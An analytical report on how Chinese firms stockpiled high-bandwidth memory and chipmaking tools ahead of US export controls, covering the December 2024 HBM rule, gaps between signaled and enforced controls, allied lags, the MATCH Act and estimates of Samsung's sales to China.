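# Chinese stockpiling of high-bandwidth memory and chip packaging tools before export controls

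## High-bandwidth memory, packaging tools and the rules that restricted them

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is computer memory that sits directly beside an AI processor and feeds it data quickly. Almost every chip for training or running large AI models uses it. Three companies make nearly all of it: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. On 2 December 2024 the US government announced a ban on selling it to China. Chinese firms, notably the electronics company Huawei, had reportedly bought millions of units by the time the ban took effect, and Chinese chipmakers had also imported large amounts of production equipment ahead of successive controls. The number of AI chips China can make depends partly on how much remains of those purchases, and a treaty requiring its parties to declare their AI hardware would also have to account for them.

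An early purchase counts as stockpiling against an export control only if the control covered the item. So an estimate of stockpiling has to start with what the goods are and which of them the controls covered.

### What a stack is

Ordinary working memory, or DRAM, sits on a circuit board some distance from the processor. HBM makers instead pile up several DRAM dies, each a single piece of silicon circuitry, and connect them with tiny vertical wires through the silicon, called through-silicon vias (TSVs). A logic die at the bottom passes data to and from the processor. The finished pile is called a stack, and HBM stockpiles are usually counted in stacks.

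HBM is fast mostly because it has many data lines. According to Micron, a circuit board has room for only about 384 data lines per processor, whereas a single HBM stack has 1,024. Bandwidth, the amount of data moved per second, is the number of lines times the speed of each. At 3.2 gigabits per second per line and eight bits per byte, a stack with 1,024 lines moves about 410 gigabytes per second (GB/s).

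HBM2E is the generation that matters most in the argument over the ban. *HBM2E*, from the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering, describes Samsung's version as eight dies holding 16 gigabytes, with a third more performance than HBM2. HBM3 roughly doubled HBM2E's bandwidth. HBM3E passes 1,200 GB/s and holds 24 gigabytes with eight dies or 36 with twelve, according to Micron's *High-bandwidth memory*. A count of stacks therefore means little without knowing their generation. A million twelve-die HBM3E stacks hold more than twice as much data as a million of Samsung's HBM2E stacks and move it about three times as fast.

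An AI accelerator, a processor specialized for AI work, does arithmetic far faster than ordinary memory can supply the numbers. CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues in *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* that an operator with 100,000 accelerators, each costing tens of thousands of dollars, cannot afford to let them sit idle for lack of data most of the time. It also cites an estimate by Dylan Patel, head of the research firm SemiAnalysis, that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) makes up roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip.

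A processor designed for HBM can't be finished without it, because a packaging firm must mount the processor and its memory stacks side by side on a silicon interposer. Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerator uses eight stacks. The research firm Rhodium Group reported in *Slaying Self-Reliance* that no Chinese memory producer could make HBM2E when the ban came. Huawei's earlier 910B relied on HBM2E from Samsung. More than a year after the ban, Grunewald and Akula (2026), in *High-Bandwidth Memory*, still placed CXMT, China's leading DRAM maker, at the second generation of HBM, comparable to what South Korean firms first produced in 2016.

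HBM is also easy to stockpile because memory makers sell it as a separate part. Micron ships HBM2E as a tested stack, and the customer then hires a packaging firm to join it to the processor. A buyer can therefore take delivery of HBM before it has any processors.

### From wafer to stack

Making a stack begins like making any other DRAM. Front-end equipment (lithography, etching, deposition and other machines that make circuits on a wafer) builds the memory cells. An etcher cuts deep, narrow holes for the TSVs, and the manufacturer fills them with metal. A grinder thins the wafer from the back, and a "reveal" etch removes the last silicon covering the buried ends of the TSVs.

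Saws or lasers then cut the dies from the wafer, and a thermal compression bonder, or TC bonder, uses heat and pressure to join them in a stack. Testers check both the dies and the finished stack, since one defective die can ruin the good ones stacked with it. The tools for thinning, cutting, stacking, bonding, packaging and testing are called back-end equipment.

The etchers used in the two TSV etching steps could fit in either group because they resemble front-end equipment but are used for stacking. Two analysts sorting the same import records could easily classify them differently. This matters because the US rule treated these etchers much more strictly than the grinders and bonders that work on the same wafers.

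### What the December 2024 rule restricted

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, set out the ban in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The memory control is based on memory bandwidth density, which is the bandwidth of a stack in GB/s divided by its area in square millimetres. If the stack sits in a package, the package's bandwidth and area are used instead. Memory above 2 GB/s per mm² needs a licence for export to China, Macau and the other countries in the same restricted group. The Bureau presumes that it will refuse the licence unless the recipient belongs to a company headquartered outside those places. It chose density over plain bandwidth so that chip designers could not escape the control by using more, smaller stacks.

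The rule also requires a licence for HBM going to Chinese-headquartered firms in other countries, so a Chinese company cannot avoid the ban by taking delivery through a foreign subsidiary. Buying from a Korean maker does not avoid it either, because under a foreign direct product rule the United States claims jurisdiction over certain goods made abroad with American technology or tools. CSIS notes that Samsung and SK Hynix use American equipment for all their chips.

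A narrow exception lets suppliers from the United States or a listed partner country ship slower HBM, below 3.3 GB/s per mm², without an individual licence. The firm that designs the finished chip must buy the HBM directly, the HBM must go straight to the packaging site, and the finished chip generally has to stay below the performance limits for AI processors. If the packaging site is not under US or allied control, the finished chips must first return to the supplier, which compares the number of stacks inside them with the number it shipped. If the counts differ by more than 1 percent, the supplier must resolve the discrepancy before doing further business.

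These two numbers, 2 and 3.3, probably explain why secondary accounts disagree about HBM2E. SemiAnalysis has described the ban as covering memory "more advanced than HBM2E", which would leave HBM2E unrestricted. Rhodium Group and CSIS both said the ban included HBM2E, but CSIS gave 3.3 as the threshold for the countrywide control. The rule's text sets that threshold at 2 and uses 3.3 only for the exception.

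An HBM2E stack with a bandwidth of 410 GB/s exceeds the control threshold of 2 GB/s per mm² if its area is below 205 mm², and the exception's limit of 3.3 if its area is below about 124 mm². If the stack measured 10 by 11 millimetres, its density would be 410/110, or 3.7, which is too high for the exception. An HBM2 stack of the same size, at roughly 308 GB/s, would have a density of 2.8, so it would be controlled but eligible for the exception. This is consistent with what US officials told CSIS, that they meant to allow HBM2 exports with strict checks on the end user.

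The assumed dimensions affect only whether the exception applies. The controls covered HBM2E, since the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that "All HBM stacks currently in production exceed this threshold." An estimator who took the SemiAnalysis wording literally would leave HBM2E out of the count, even though Huawei was using it in the 910B.

This control does not cover memory already joined to a processor, as long as the combined chip's main function is processing. Licensing then depends on the processor's performance. An imported accelerator therefore brings HBM into China without counting as an import of HBM stacks. One example is Nvidia's H200, which uses HBM3E. Grunewald and Akula report that the Trump administration decided to let China buy it.

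### The tools it added, and those it left out

The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024), counted 24 types of equipment and three types of software among the new controls. Some need a licence for export to anywhere in China, while others need one depending on who the buyer is or what the buyer makes. The countrywide list in the Bureau of Industry and Security's text includes surprisingly few items for turning DRAM wafers into stacks.

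| Step | Tool | Group | Countrywide licence requirement for China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting the TSV holes | TSV etcher | Front end, by machine type | Yes, if it etches faster than 7 microns a minute, with depth varying by 2 percent or less, in holes at least ten times as deep as wide |
| Thinning the wafer | Grinder | Back end | No |
| Exposing the vias | Reveal etcher | Front end, by machine type | Yes, if it detects when the vias appear and corrects for uneven grinding, among other features |
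| Joining the dies | TC bonder | Back end | No |
| Testing | Memory tester | Back end | No |

Equipment for thinning and bonding appears only in an older, lightly controlled category that requires no licence for China as a destination. Grunewald and Akula point to a related omission, hybrid bonding. This technique joins dies in a thinner stack, and they expect future generations of HBM to need it.

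A bonder can still require a licence because of who is buying it. Since October 2022 US law has barred American firms from knowingly supplying almost anything to Chinese plants that make advanced chips, and the December rule changed the definition of advanced DRAM to include HBM. (The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) amended and clarified the December rule the following month, so the later text is the one to use when applying that definition now.) The Bureau also designated sixteen entities linked to advanced chipmaking, including plants connected to Huawei. A much longer list of foreign-made equipment can need a US licence when it is destined for these entities. CXMT was not one of them, nor was it one of the 140 companies that the United States added that day to its Entity List, a register of foreign firms that Americans may not supply with controlled goods without a licence.

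A foreign-made tool on the controlled list can fall under US jurisdiction if it contains a single chip made with American equipment. CSIS thought this rule could conceivably cover every chipmaking tool on Earth, but it exempts many shipments from 33 countries, including Japan and most EU members, and from others that adopt equivalent controls. South Korea was not among the 33. The memory ban has no comparable exemption for suppliers' home countries. The US enforcement date therefore determines when HBM sales became unlawful, but for a Japanese or Dutch tool, the date may depend on a matching control, meaning a rule by the supplier's own government that covers the same goods.

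### Memory, tools and spare parts

Unlike packaging tools, the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that Chinese firms stockpiled is used up in production. Each 910C accelerator takes eight stacks, so an HBM stockpile is best measured by the number of accelerators it can supply.

An etcher or bonder bought in 2024 may produce dies or stacks for years, so comparing tools with stockpiled memory requires converting the number of machines into a rate of output. A machine still in its crate when the rule took effect could also go into service later. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that moving a machine from a Chinese warehouse to the plant that was its intended user at the time of export is not a new transfer, and does not trigger the new licence requirements for transfers within the country.

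How long a stockpiled machine keeps running depends on spare parts. Parts are used up, as memory is, but they preserve production capacity. Parts designed specially for a controlled tool generally fall under the same control as the tool, and so do the software keys that some machines need to operate, even if the original sale required no licence. According to Rhodium Group, a central American bet is that without foreign help to maintain complex lithography, deposition and etching tools, Chinese factories' yields (the share of chips that work) would fall to critically low levels. That forecast dates from December 2024, and a large store of parts would make it less likely to come true. A count of stockpiled machines is therefore more useful with a separate count of parts.

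### Early buying and later smuggling

Purchases before an enforcement date were generally lawful. Buyers expected controls and ordered early, and suppliers shipped openly. CSIS mentions end-user and end-use restrictions on memory before December 2024, but judged their effect strategically insignificant. The record for tools is less clear. Industry sources told CSIS that Huawei, the chip manufacturer SMIC and others had obtained American equipment through shell companies that deceived the exporters, so some of the tools now in Chinese plants were acquired unlawfully, even though they arrived early.

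The best-described diversion of memory relied on the gap in the controls for HBM already attached to a processor. Grunewald and Akula write that in late 2024 and early 2025, several Taiwanese companies reportedly attached Samsung stacks loosely to very simple processor chips, so that the product looked compliant and the buyer in China could remove the memory. The purpose is clearer than the legality of each sale. Grunewald and Akula call the practice a loophole, but they also want the US government to investigate whether the companies knowingly violated the controls. SemiAnalysis concluded that the practice had been contained, because the revenues of the companies involved had returned to normal. This is decent evidence that those companies stopped, but it doesn't rule out the same trade through firms that nobody was watching.

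Open purchases of high-bandwidth memory are easier to trace than diverted stacks. They leave orders, customs entries and a rise in the supplier's sales to China, all recorded under roughly the right description. Diverted stacks may cross the border declared as cheap processors from Taiwan, or leave no entry at all. A Samsung stack works the same in a Huawei accelerator however it arrived, so an inventory taken today has to include both. An estimate based only on sales before the ban will miss whatever arrived afterwards.

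## Measuring the time between a signaled control and an enforced one

A buyer who expects an export control can stock up from the day the news gets out until the day unlicensed shipments become unlawful. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, SemiAnalysis, 2025) describes a one-month gap for HBM, in December 2024. But the press had been reporting on the coming ban since the summer, and buyers could act on those reports from then on. An estimate based on the wrong dates will include the wrong shipments, even if the trade data are good.

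The time between a signaled control and an enforced one has up to three parts. The warning period runs from the signal date, when credible reporting or an official statement first shows that a specific control is coming, to the announcement date, when the government publishes the rule. The compliance period runs from the announcement date to the enforcement date, when shipping without a licence begins to violate the rule. The allied lag runs from US enforcement to a matching control in Japan, the Netherlands or South Korea, and matters only for goods that the US rule leaves to those governments.

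Separating these periods helps because the buyer's position changes from one to the next. Before the announcement, buyers have to guess what the rule will cover, but every supplier can still sell to them. Once the rule is published, they know what to order and how many days they have to do it. When the US rule takes effect, American suppliers must stop selling, but a Japanese or Dutch competitor may be able to keep selling similar machines for months.

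### Choosing the dates

Exporters had 29 days to comply with the HBM controls, from 2 December 2024, when the Bureau of Industry and Security released the rule, to 31 December, the compliance date set in its text. The official dates are easy to misread because the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, lists 2 December as the rule's effective date and 5 December as its publication date (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024). Treating the effective date as the enforcement date for memory would suggest that there was no compliance period, while counting from publication would give 26 days.

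One document can also have several enforcement dates. The December rule's new "red flags" (signs of diversion that exporters must look out for) applied immediately, while the memory and equipment controls had the later date. Anyone measuring the delay therefore needs the compliance date for the particular item.

Choosing the signal date takes more judgment. A report should count only if it identifies the goods and attributes to the government a plan to control them. A senator's call for tougher controls doesn't qualify, nor does an analyst's prediction of them. The estimator should also choose the date before looking at the import figures. Otherwise they may pick the report closest to a jump in imports, and the jump will then seem to confirm the choice.

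At least three dates could count as the signal for the HBM controls. On 11 June 2024, Bloomberg reported early discussions in Washington about limiting HBM exports. On 31 July, it reported that the administration was considering a rule that would cover HBM2 and everything newer. On 10 September, Alan Estevez, the official then in charge of US export controls, said publicly in Seoul that HBM capacity should serve the needs of the United States and its allies. Enforcement began on 31 December, 203, 153 and 112 days after these dates. If Chinese firms had bought at a steady rate, they would have bought about 80 percent more memory in the period starting in June than in the one starting in September.

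The July date fits the definition best. The June report described early talks rather than a plan, and by September the plan had been public for weeks. But buyers may have acted before any of these dates. Reuters reported on 6 August 2024 that Chinese firms had been buying more Samsung HBM since early that year. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* notes that the Biden administration updated its chip controls every year from October 2022, and Patel and colleagues add that the contents were usually easy to anticipate, so buyers could have expected new controls before any public signal. The public signal date is therefore the latest that buyers could have learned of a control, and an estimate should include results for both an early and a late date.

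### The dates for six controls

The table applies these rules to the main controls since 2022 and to the MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress that would press allies to adopt matching controls. The signal dates come from press reports, except for the MATCH Act's, which is the date the bill was introduced. The announcement and enforcement dates come from the governments.

| Control | Signal date | Announcement date | Enforcement date | Warning period (days) | Compliance period (days) | Allied lag (days) |
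|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US rule of October 2022, chipmaking tools | 11 Sep 2022 | 7 Oct 2022 | 7 Oct 2022 | 26 | 0 | See the next two rows |
| Japanese rule of 2023 | 27 Jan 2023 | 23 May 2023 | 23 Jul 2023 | 116 | 61 | 289 |
| Dutch rule of 2023 | 27 Jan 2023 | 30 Jun 2023 | 1 Sep 2023 | 154 | 63 | 329 |
| US rule of October 2023 | 2 Oct 2023 | 17 Oct 2023 | 17 Nov 2023 | 15 | 31 | 295, for two Dutch lithography models |
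| US HBM rule of December 2024 | 31 Jul 2024 | 2 Dec 2024 | 31 Dec 2024 | 124 | 29 | None, since the US rule covers foreign makers |
| MATCH Act | 2 Apr 2026 | Not law by 4 Dec 2026 | None yet | 246 by 4 Dec 2026 | Not known | Deadline of 150 or 240 days after enactment |

The October 2022 row gives the dates for the controls on tools. The same rule's controls on advanced chips took effect on 21 October, 14 days after the announcement. The signal date is 11 September, when Reuters reported that the Commerce Department planned to issue a general rule with the restrictions it had already sent by letter to three American toolmakers.

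The Japanese and Dutch rows start from 27 January 2023, when the press reported that both countries had agreed with Washington to restrict chipmaking tools. The Dutch trade minister told parliament about the planned controls on 8 March, and Japan published a draft list of 23 types of equipment on 31 March, 53 days before its final rule. A stricter measure might start from these later announcements, because nobody had published the deal's terms when the press reported it in January.

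The warning period for the US rule of October 2023 is the most sensitive to the choice of starting date. Reuters reported on 2 October that the United States had told China to expect updated rules on AI chips and chipmaking tools that month. Counting from that report gives 15 days. The Wall Street Journal had reported on 27 June that new limits on AI chips were under consideration, and counting from then gives 112 days for chips.

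### What creates each delay

Officials spend much of the warning period writing the rule and getting other people to agree to it. The HBM rule is more than 46,000 words long, including its explanations, and it amended eleven parts of the US export regulations. Several government departments have to approve a rule like this, and officials also discuss it with allied governments and sometimes with the companies it will affect. Each additional person involved is another possible source for reporters. Patel and colleagues blame both the US government and the media for advertising the HBM restrictions for many months before they came out.

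Public consultation only sometimes lengthens the gap between a signaled control and an enforced one. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the HBM rule as an interim final rule, which binds exporters before the public has commented on it. Comments were due on 31 January 2025, a month after the memory ban took effect, so consultation added nothing to the gap. Japan consulted the public on its draft in 2023 before issuing the final rule, which accounts for part of its 116-day warning period.

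The compliance period gives exporters time to work out which of their products the rule covers, check their customers and apply for licences. For HBM, they had to calculate the bandwidth density of each product, which no earlier rule had required.

US export rules often contain a savings clause, which lets cargo already loaded or travelling to the port complete its journey under the old rules. Customs data record arrivals, so a Chinese import recorded after enforcement can still be lawful. Memory usually travels by air and arrives within days, but a large machine can take weeks. Estimates should therefore count imports until somewhat after the control takes effect.

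The allied lag arises partly because the United States has tended to act first and let the Netherlands and Japan follow in their own time, as ChinaTalk describes. Each government then needs its own legal instrument and has to defend it at home. Allied companies also have sales to lose. Zhang (2026) reports in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* that China accounted for 29.1 percent of 2025 net sales at ASML, the Dutch company that dominates advanced lithography. Patel and colleagues write that Japanese toolmakers are happy to sell during the lag, and that charges for rush orders raise their margins. A government that delays a matching control lets its own companies make sales their American rivals can't. Those companies therefore have little reason to ask for speed, though this doesn't prove that any government delayed in order to allow the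 sales.

### How much a buyer can get in the time

The length of a gap puts a ceiling on what anyone can buy in it. Suppliers can deliver only what they had in stock at the start plus what they make before the end:

Q ≤ S + P × T

Q is the quantity bought in the gap, S is the suppliers' finished stock on the first day, P is their output per day, and T is the number of days. S and P should include every supplier whose goods could reach the buyer, and S should also include stock held by distributors.

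Suppose, with invented numbers, that a memory maker has 1 million stacks in stock and makes 400,000 a month. Over a five-month gap it can deliver at most 3 million. If a report claims that buyers took all 3 million in the last month, the maker must have begun that month with at least 2.6 million stacks, or six and a half months' output. That is possible only if it had sold almost nothing during the previous four months. Rearranging the formula as S ≥ Q − P × T converts a claim about sales into a claim about inventory, which can be compared with the company's accounts.

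Adding separate ceilings for the warning and compliance periods counts the opening stock twice if each ceiling assumes a full warehouse at the start of its period. In the same example, the stock that buyers took in the first four months was no longer available in the fifth.

An error in T directly changes the ceiling. Patel and colleagues say that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks in the HBM gap, but they call that period "1-month" in one sentence and "that one quarter" a few sentences later. A quarter allows about three times as much new production as a month, so the 7 million figure is much easier to reconcile with a factory's output if the gap lasted a quarter.

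The true maximum is usually lower than the formula's because suppliers also have other customers. Suppliers also can't raise output quickly, because making DRAM takes months. Most of the stacks finished during a 29-day compliance period came from wafers already in production before the announcement, so the supplier can only decide who gets them. Over a longer gap, it can start extra wafers and sell the resulting stacks before the deadline. The distinction between orders and deliveries matters more for tools. A chipmaker can order years' worth of machines in a week, but Q includes only those the toolmaker can ship before enforcement.

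### Do allied controls lag by six months, or never come?

Patel and colleagues claim, "In many instances, matching controls are delayed by 6 months or never." The 2023 rules support the claim of delay but suggest that six months was too short. Japan's controls took force 289 days (about nine and a half months) after the US tool controls of October 2022, and the Dutch controls took force 329 days (about eleven months) after them. Six months is about right for Japan only if counted from the reported deal of January 2023, which came 177 days before Japan's controls took force and 217 days before the Dutch ones did.

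Two later Dutch rules make the lag behind US controls less uniform. In September 2024, with one day's notice, the Netherlands began to require its own licences for two older ASML lithography models, the 1970i and 1980i. This was 295 days after the US rule of October 2023 took effect. But the United States had already claimed jurisdiction over some sales of these machines, so for those sales the Dutch rule largely changed who issued the licence. In January 2025 the Dutch government announced new controls on measuring and inspection equipment, broadly matching those the United States had added the month before. They took effect on 1 April 2025, 91 days after the US compliance date.

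Other countries have never matched some US controls, and the clearest case is maintenance. American toolmakers may not service machines in Chinese plants that make advanced chips. ChinaTalk reported in 2026, more than three years after the US restriction, that the Netherlands and Japan still allowed their companies to do so, even for machines they could no longer sell there. Patel and colleagues found no Japanese or Dutch controls on re-export through third countries, and they expected Swiss makers of vacuum parts to keep shipping because Switzerland had no controls of this kind. They also wrote in September 2025 that CXMT could still buy advanced TSV equipment from Japanese suppliers.

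The claim holds as a tendency, though it rests on only a handful of rules. Using six months as a standard figure would be a mistake, because it would nearly halve the Dutch gap of 2023 and double the one of early 2025. It also does not apply to the memory ban, where the United States applied its own rule to Korean makers from the start. The estimator should look up the date for each item and each supplier country.

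A matching rule can also leave sales largely unchanged, because a licence requirement stops sales only if officials refuse the licences. Patel and colleagues note that China could still import ASML's 1980 series in 2025, including for some SMIC plants, even though these machines can make 7-nanometre-class chips. For those plants, the allied lag had in practice not ended, regardless of when the rule legally took effect.

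### The MATCH Act

House members introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act on 2 April 2026 to address the lag in allied controls. A Senate companion followed on 8 April (Broadband Breakfast, *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*, 2026). The bill would have US officials negotiate with allied supplier countries for a fixed period. If those countries did not adopt equivalent controls, the Commerce Department would have to extend US controls to their equipment.

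The original text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) set the deadline at 150 days after enactment and allowed a single waiver of up to 90 more. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), a substitute text for the House Foreign Affairs Committee, raised the deadline to 240 days and cut the waiver to 60, which increased the longest possible wait from 240 days to 300.

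Press accounts in the autumn still disagreed on how long allies would have. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), from Chinese state media, reported 150 days in late November, while Zhang reported 150 days plus up to 90 more for the Senate version. Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* reported eight months, which matches the House substitute.

By 4 December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. Her sources described few changes to the text. One change softened the maintenance provisions by requiring foreign toolmakers to get US permission to service restricted machines, rather than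 banning the work outright. It was still unclear which deadline had survived, so an estimate made at that point should allow for both.

The bill had already given 246 days of warning by 4 December. If it had become law that day and allied controls had taken effect exactly at the deadline, the gap would have been 396 days under the original text and as many as 546 under the substitute with its waiver. Even the shorter figure is more than two and a half times the HBM gap. Allies could act sooner, but they could also act later, because both House texts set a deadline for deciding whether allies have complied but not for putting the extended US controls into force.

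Buyers also have an unusually clear list of the tools that may be controlled. The bill's original text would cover all immersion lithography machines and all tools for etching TSVs or depositing material in them, whatever their performance. The December 2024 rule covered only TSV etchers above certain performance levels, so a Chinese memory maker reading the bill in April could see that the slower etchers it could still buy might soon need a licence too.

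Under either House text, officials could grant the waiver only if they certified that delay is in the national interest despite the risk of further stockpiling, and reported the "concrete and verifiable interim steps" they had taken to prevent it. These requirements apply only to the extension, and neither text requires such steps during the first 150 or 240 days.

### Ways to shorten a gap

The simplest remedy is to make a rule binding on the day it is announced, as the United States did with its tool controls in October 2022. A government can also bring the effective date forward after announcing a rule. On 23 October 2023, six days after announcing that month's rule, US officials told Nvidia that the licence requirement for its most powerful data-centre chips applied immediately instead of from 17 November.

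Making the HBM controls effective immediately would have shortened the 153-day gap by 29 days, or 19 percent. It could have prevented a much larger share of the purchases, because buyers who know the exact deadline have a strong reason to hurry. The burden falls on exporters, who may have goods at the airport and contracts they can no longer perform. A long technical rule is also likely to contain errors that nobody outside the government has had a chance to find. The Bureau of Industry and Security had to amend and clarify the December 2024 rule within about a month. US law makes it fairly easy to put export control rules into effect immediately, because it exempts them from most of the usual requirements for advance notice, comment and court review. That exemption also leaves companies with few ways to object to a bad rule.

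Under interim licensing, the government requires a licence for the named goods as soon as it decides to control them, and writes the full rule afterwards. The letters that three American toolmakers received in 2022 worked roughly like this. Licensing officers can approve a customer's usual volume and hold back the rest, which targets stockpiling more precisely than a ban would. But they need to know the usual volume and have enough staff to process the applications. Letters are also unfair to the companies that get them if competitors remain free to sell. They would probably have done little about HBM, because before the December rule the United States had no clear jurisdiction over memory made in Korea, and South Korea would have had to issue the licences itself.

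Simultaneous allied rules would remove the allied lag, but negotiating them before the announcement lengthens the warning period and means more governments know about the plan. If the United States had delayed its October 2022 tool controls until Japan and the Netherlands were ready, American companies could also have kept selling for another 289 to 329 days. Waiting for allies is worthwhile only if the talks are short or interim licensing covers the goods.

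The MATCH Act would use a threat to make allies act faster. The Dutch reaction already shows the drawbacks. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament in November 2026 that the Netherlands "will not have its policies dictated to it", according to Xinhua, and his government was looking for support elsewhere in Europe. A partner that resents the pressure may adopt a matching rule and then grant licences freely. Other objections apply whether the control comes quickly or slowly. Hindustan Times argues that losing Chinese sales would shrink toolmakers' research budgets and encourage Chinese competitors. The broker Bernstein estimates that these competitors' share of their home market rose from under a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter in 2026.

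Restricting maintenance does not shorten the gap between signaling a control and enforcing it, but it makes tools bought during that gap less valuable, because they still depend on foreign support. It does not reduce the value of stockpiled HBM, which needs no maintenance.

For memory, the most valuable step is probably to make the rule take effect immediately, since suppliers can ship finished stacks within days. A month's notice matters less for tools because toolmakers can't build many extra machines in that time. They can build far more if allied controls lag by nine to eleven months, so effort on tools is better spent agreeing dates with Japan and the Netherlands.

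## Estimating how much high-bandwidth memory China bought before the ban

The usual figure for the HBM that China bought before the ban, 13 million stacks, comes from one research firm, SemiAnalysis. Nobody outside Samsung, the main seller, can look the number up, because the company won't discuss its customers and doesn't break down its Chinese revenue. But its factory capacity, its HBM revenue and Korea's export records can be used to set an upper limit on the purchases.

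### The first report

Reuters published the earliest detailed account, *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs* (Yang, Potkin and Freifeld, 2024), on 6 August 2024. It cited three unnamed sources who said that Huawei, Baidu and some startups were stockpiling Samsung's HBM. These companies had been buying more HBM since early that year, mostly HBM2E. Other buyers included the internet company Tencent and satellite manufacturers. One source said that China accounted for about 30 percent of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of 2024.

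The sources gave no count, and Yang and colleagues wrote that the volume and value of the stockpile were hard to estimate. They explained that Samsung was the main supplier because Micron had refrained from selling HBM to China since 2023, while SK Hynix had sold out its 2024 production and was concentrating on newer generations.

The 30 percent figure is useful for an estimate, but it comes from one person. In December 2024 DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, cited analysts who put China's share at 20 percent. The Asia Business Daily's *US Imposes Export Controls on HBM from China* credited the same figure to foreign media, and ChannelNews' *Samsung Unaffected By US Curbs On Chip Exports* called it a reported figure. All three may be repeating a single estimate. It's also unclear which sales count as Chinese in these percentages. Samsung supplied HBM for the H20, an Nvidia processor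 made for the Chinese market, and that memory reached China inside finished chips. If the percentages include it, they overstate sales of separate stacks.

### SemiAnalysis's counts

In April 2025, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) wrote in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* that Huawei had been able to stockpile 13 million stacks "before any HBM bans", with Samsung as China's largest supplier. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that Samsung had directly provided 11.4 million of these, including 7 million between the announcement of the ban and its enforcement, and that the rest came through other suppliers and "methods of shipment". By subtraction, Samsung sold 4.4 million stacks before the announcement, and 1.6 million came from other suppliers or by other routes.

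The April article describes the 13 million as Huawei's own stockpile, and the September article as what China as a whole had procured, although Samsung's Chinese customers had passed their stacks on to Huawei. The April article puts all of it before the ban, but the "methods of shipment" in the September article could include stacks that arrived afterwards, attached to cheap processors. Neither article gives a starting date, so some of the 4.4 million could have been bought, and even used, before 2024.

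Patel and colleagues don't explain how they counted the stacks or give a margin of error. They credit their charts to SemiAnalysis itself, in one case together with company reports. The firm has done original work on this trade, tracing the diversion of Samsung memory after the ban partly through the revenue of CoAsia Electronics, Samsung's HBM distributor in Greater China. Its analysts may well have good sources for the earlier sales too, but an outsider can't repeat the calculation.

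### A month or a quarter?

Patel and colleagues say in one place that Samsung sold the 7 million stacks in a month and in another that it took a quarter, so the shipping rate is uncertain. If the sale took 29 days, Samsung shipped about 240,000 stacks a day, or 7.3 million a month. If it took the whole fourth quarter, Samsung shipped about 2.3 million a month.

The two readings also imply very different increases in Samsung's monthly sales to China, assuming it sold the other 4.4 million stacks earlier in 2024. On the one-month reading, sales averaged 400,000 stacks a month through November and then rose about eighteenfold. On the quarterly reading, they averaged 490,000 a month through September and then rose about fivefold.

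The quarterly reading is more likely. Patel and colleagues write that exports in that quarter made up most of China's HBM, and 7 million is 54 percent of 13 million, so they seem to be using the same number for the month and the quarter. Buyers also had little reason to wait for December. Yang and colleagues reported in early August that US officials planned to publish the new restrictions that month, and a company that believed this would have hurried to buy in the summer and autumn.

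### Samsung's output

TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, estimates HBM capacity in wafers. Its *HBM3e 12-Hi Faces Yield Learning Curve and Customer Validation Challenges* (2024) put Samsung's TSV processing capacity at 120,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024. In March, TrendForce (2024) had expected about 130,000. TrendForce's news service also reported that Samsung planned to make 150,000 to 170,000 "units" a month, which are almost certainly wafers too. If they were stacks, 7 million stacks would be more than three years' output.

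Converting wafers to stacks requires a die size and a yield. If an HBM2E die measures 10 by 11 millimetres, about 580 fit on a standard 300-millimetre wafer. TrendForce, in an analysis republished by TechPowerUp, put HBM yields at around 50 to 60 percent. With eight memory dies per stack, a wafer produces 36 to 43 good stacks, and 120,000 wafers produce 4.3 to 5.2 million.

Samsung's real output in late 2024 was probably lower. TrendForce says HBM takes more than two quarters to make, so the stacks finished in December started as wafers around the middle of the year or earlier, when Samsung had less capacity. Twelve-die stacks also use more silicon. A mature product like HBM2E may have had yields above 60 percent, which would partly offset these reductions.

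Even at this high rate, Samsung couldn't have made 7 million stacks in 29 days. It would have needed at least 2 million finished stacks in storage on 2 December, and would have had to send China everything it made that month. If China could get only a third of Samsung's output, the stock in storage would have had to exceed 5 million stacks, or three to four months of production for Chinese customers. Over a full quarter, a one-third share would supply 4.3 to 5.2 million stacks, and an opening stock of about 2 or 3 million would cover the rest.

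Samsung could have had a couple of million spare stacks, though none of the evidence for this is a measurement of its inventory. It was struggling to qualify its newer HBM with Nvidia, and Patel and colleagues say it turned to Chinese customers because it had failed to get into the supply chain for Western accelerators. TrendForce thought any oversupply in 2025 would most likely affect HBM2E and HBM3.

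Samsung's own sales forecast casts doubt on the figure of 7 million stacks. The company told investors in January 2024 that advanced HBM would make up 90 percent of its HBM sales volume in the second half of that year, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics "HBM Sales Volume Sets Record... 4Q Up 3.5x YoY"*. That would leave about 10 percent for HBM2E and older generations, or roughly half a million stacks a month at most. At that rate, 7 million stacks would take more than a year to make.

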